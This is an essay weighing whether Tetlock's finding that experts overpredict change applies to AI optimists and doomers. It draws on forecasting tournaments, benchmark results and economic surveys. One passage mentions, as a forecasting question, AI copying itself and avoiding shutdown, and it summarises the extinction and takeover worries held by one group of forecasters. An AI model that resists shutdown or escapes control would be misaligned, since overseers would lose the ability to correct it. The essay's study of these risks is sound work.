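Another approach is to score forecasters before anyone knows the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues asked people to predict other forecasters' forecasts. On questions with checkable answers, people scored this way were as accurate as those scored on actual outcomes. But the method can't reveal an error that everyone shares. If a whole group overestimates the chance of a catastrophe, its members can score well by predicting one another's overestimates.

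## What does the finding imply for AI optimists and doomers?

AI optimists expect advanced AI to bring rapid growth and scientific progress, while AI doomers expect it to cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Both expect drastic change. If Tetlock's boomsters and doomsters both overestimated the probability of change, AI optimists and doomers may be making the same mistake.

No published study seems to have placed AI experts on Tetlock's boomster–doomster scale, so applying his finding to them is an inference from one group of experts to another. So far, most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve. Forecasts of AI's economic effects and of an AI catastrophe are still largely untested.

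### The argument by analogy

Writing about a conference in Berkeley, the newsletter Understanding AI applies the label "AGI-pilled" to two people with different messages. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most mental work.) Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon reaches human level, improves itself and greatly speeds up science and economic growth. Nate Soares believes that superintelligent AI will kill everyone. Kokotajlo also worries about catastrophe, so the two are closer together than Simon and Ehrlich were, but their forecasts share a step:

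P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe if there is powerful AI)

P(abundance) = P(powerful AI) × P(abundance if there is powerful AI)

Suppose an optimist and a doomer both put the chance of powerful AI by 2035 at 80%. If it arrives, the optimist sees a 70% chance of abundance, and the doomer sees a 70% chance of catastrophe. Each therefore gives the predicted outcome a 56% chance overall. If the chance of powerful AI is really 40%, that figure should be 28%, even for a forecaster who is right about what powerful AI would do. Averaging the two forecasts would not remove this error, just as averaging a boomster's and a doomster's forecasts did not correct their shared underestimate of the chance that the status quo would continue.

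The missing forecast would have to come from people who expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) defend such a view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They say that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and that readers who came to accept their view because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it. The view is mainly about how fast people and organizations can put AI to use, so a run of impressive new models doesn't refute it.

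People in this camp can be hedgehogs too if they answer every question about AI by pointing to the slow spread of electricity. Thinking style mattered more than outlook in Tetlock's study, so an optimist or doomer who reasons like a fox may overpredict change only slightly.

A more basic weakness of the analogy is that Tetlock's finding is an average over thousands of forecasts about many countries, whereas the arrival of powerful AI is a single development with no obvious comparable cases. A tendency to overpredict change is a reason to consider a particular change somewhat less likely, but it can't show that the change won't happen.

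*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, discusses a similar worry about whether to trust AI experts, citing a long-term study in which political experts did worse than crude extrapolation. It argues that although individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, long-run technical progress is often regular, as it has been in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy. If so, AI forecasters have a trend to extrapolate, unlike forecasters of coups.

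### The 2022 tournament

The best test of these ideas began with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before ChatGPT's release. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is a researcher, recruited 80 superforecasters (people selected for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments) and 89 experts on the risks it covered.

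*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then debated in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Finally, the organizers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone debated again and submitted new individual forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this and could earn bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting what other participants would say.

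The median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 6% chance of human extinction by then, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). The median superforecaster said 9% and 1%, and few people changed their minds. The gap between the two groups was widest on AI, where the median AI expert put the risk of extinction at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%.

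Participants who estimated a higher risk from AI also tended to estimate higher risks from engineered diseases and nuclear war. This suggests that some participants were more pessimistic about the world in general, and it is the closest thing in the tournament to a doomster scale. But the experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common.

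*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a pattern that fits the analogy better. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when their forecasts won't be tested soon. A simpler possible explanation is that someone who thinks only much more advanced AI will be dangerous has no reason to make extreme forecasts about the next two years.

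By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers (a count that presumably treats different deadlines as separate questions). The table shows how much probability each group had given to what actually happened on four AI questions, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
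| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Experts and superforecasters both expected too little progress, and superforecasters missed by more. If the four questions were independent, the results would favor the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But the same improvement in language models drove all four results, so they are far from independent and the evidence is much weaker.

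On green technology, both groups made the opposite error and predicted too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts predicted more change than superforecasters on both topics, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about green technology. Across all questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

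Neither the typical superforecaster nor the typical expert beat the no-change rule or the trend rule. Both rules do well on unlikely events that don't happen and on quantities that change slowly, and many of the 38 questions were about one or the other. The median of all the forecasts was much better than the typical individual's forecast. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

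An earlier set of forecasts gave a similar result for AI. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, arranged forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters underestimated progress the most. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters still underestimated it.

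### Todd's scoring, and why the baselines disagree

Most forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress after 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that the leaders' six-month predictions would take six to 18 months to come true would have done well.

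| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
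| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher, asked in December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's. Even *AI 2027*, which many readers considered extreme, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, though, events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts.

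The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to give the opposite result. Of its five settled predictions, only the Olympiad gold medal came true. The four misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that it would soon write 90% of code. But the site collects the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be among the boldest, and it counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a miss. Its results are compatible with Todd's finding that company leaders were a little early. Todd's evidence is also limited, since it covers only 18 months and many of his measures rise together when models improve.

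These results look like the reverse of Tetlock's finding, partly because of the choice of baseline. The no-change and trend baselines usually produce similar forecasts about borders but conflicting ones about AI. Suppose a model's benchmark score has risen from 2.5% to 5% to 10% over two years.

| Rule | Next year | In two years | In three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 10% | 10% | 10% |
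| Add 5 points every year | 15% | 20% | 25% |
| Double every year | 20% | 40% | 80% |

Someone who predicts 10% is predicting that progress will suddenly stop, which would itself be a big change. A forecaster who has learned from politics that things usually stay the same may therefore do badly on AI. This could be why superforecasters underestimated AI progress so much, though nobody has tested that explanation directly.

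Following the trend still requires judgment, because "the recent rate of change" can mean points or percentages. Todd says he had not fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. In early 2025 he was also unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or slow to the older trend, so he often predicted something in between. The faster trend continued, but it won't always. In the table's last row, the doubling must end before the fourth year because no score can exceed 100%.

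The record of AI capabilities counts against the simplest version of the analogy, because optimists and doomers who expected rapid technical progress were closer to the truth than people who expected little.

### Economic effects

A forecast that AI will be very capable is different from a forecast that it will transform the economy, because companies first have to find uses for it, reorganize their work and sometimes wait for regulators. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) separated the two forecasts in a survey of academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public.

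The median member of every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual US growth of only 2.5%. That is above the usual medium-run forecast of 2.0% but would still fall in the middle band of Tetlock's GDP question. By that measure at least, even the typical employee of an AI company was not a boomster about the economy. The analogy may apply more to the most prominent people at each end of the debate than to the typical professional.

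The researchers then asked people to suppose that AI surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. In that case, experts expected the economy to be growing about 4% a year by 2050. At that rate an economy doubles in about 18 years, compared with 35 years at 2%. They also expected the share of adults in the labor force to fall from 62% to 55%, and attributed about half of the fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI.

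Disagreement about long-run growth and employment came mostly from different views of how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less from different views of how fast AI would improve. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues cite economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. They also cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who give roughly even odds of "explosive" growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labor. Faster progress on benchmarks would not by itself settle which of these views is right.

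AI has so far had no large effect on GDP or total employment, as the slow-diffusion view predicts. But Todd and most other forecasters also expected no large effect by now, so this is weak evidence against people who expect one later. AI companies' revenue, however, grew faster than forecast, which is evidence for faster diffusion. Revenue of $100 billion is only about 0.3% of US GDP, so revenue can exceed every forecast without visibly changing national growth.

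GDP growth rates have been fairly stable, so the no-change and trend baselines for them are nearly the same, unlike those for benchmark scores. A forecast of explosive economic growth departs from both GDP baselines, so Tetlock's warning about overpredicting change applies more naturally to it than to forecasts of AI capabilities.

### Catastrophe and abundance

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for questions whose answers might change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues also describe the study in a journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

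At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, and the median skeptic gave 0.10%. At the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

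Both groups expected powerful AI. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median worried participant gave 88%. Dividing the final risk estimates by these figures gives the chance of catastrophe by 2100 if such AI arrives, which is about 23% for the worried group and 0.13% for the skeptics. This is approximate, because the medians may come from different people. Nearly all of their disagreement was about what powerful AI would do and how soon, so evidence that it is arriving early would not resolve it.

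The participants expected near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities to do little to resolve the dispute. One of the best questions they found was whether independent testers would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

One reason for the gap resembles Tetlock's contrast between base rates and stories. Skeptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group started from cases in which the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, led to the extinction of many others. Both groups were using history, but they disagreed about which cases were comparable, and Tetlock's finding doesn't show which group chose the right ones.

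The skeptics also expected AI to bring major change eventually. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045. They gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI within the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, compared with the worried group's 40%. If the worried group overpredicts change, its main error may be expecting change too soon.

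The tournament's short-run results don't show who judges catastrophic risk better. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Estimates can also depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction ("1 in" some number) instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. Experts and superforecasters are probably less sensitive to wording, but nobody knows by how much. As with nuclear war, the absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence about who judged the risk correctly.

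Forecasts of abundance have a similar problem. Record benchmark scores show that AI can solve hard problems, but even very fast economic growth would not show that most people will benefit. In one model described by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. For an optimist to be right, AI must become capable enough, spread through the economy and benefit most people, and the world must avoid catastrophe. If each of these four conditions had an 80% chance given the ones before it, there would be a 41% chance of meeting them all.
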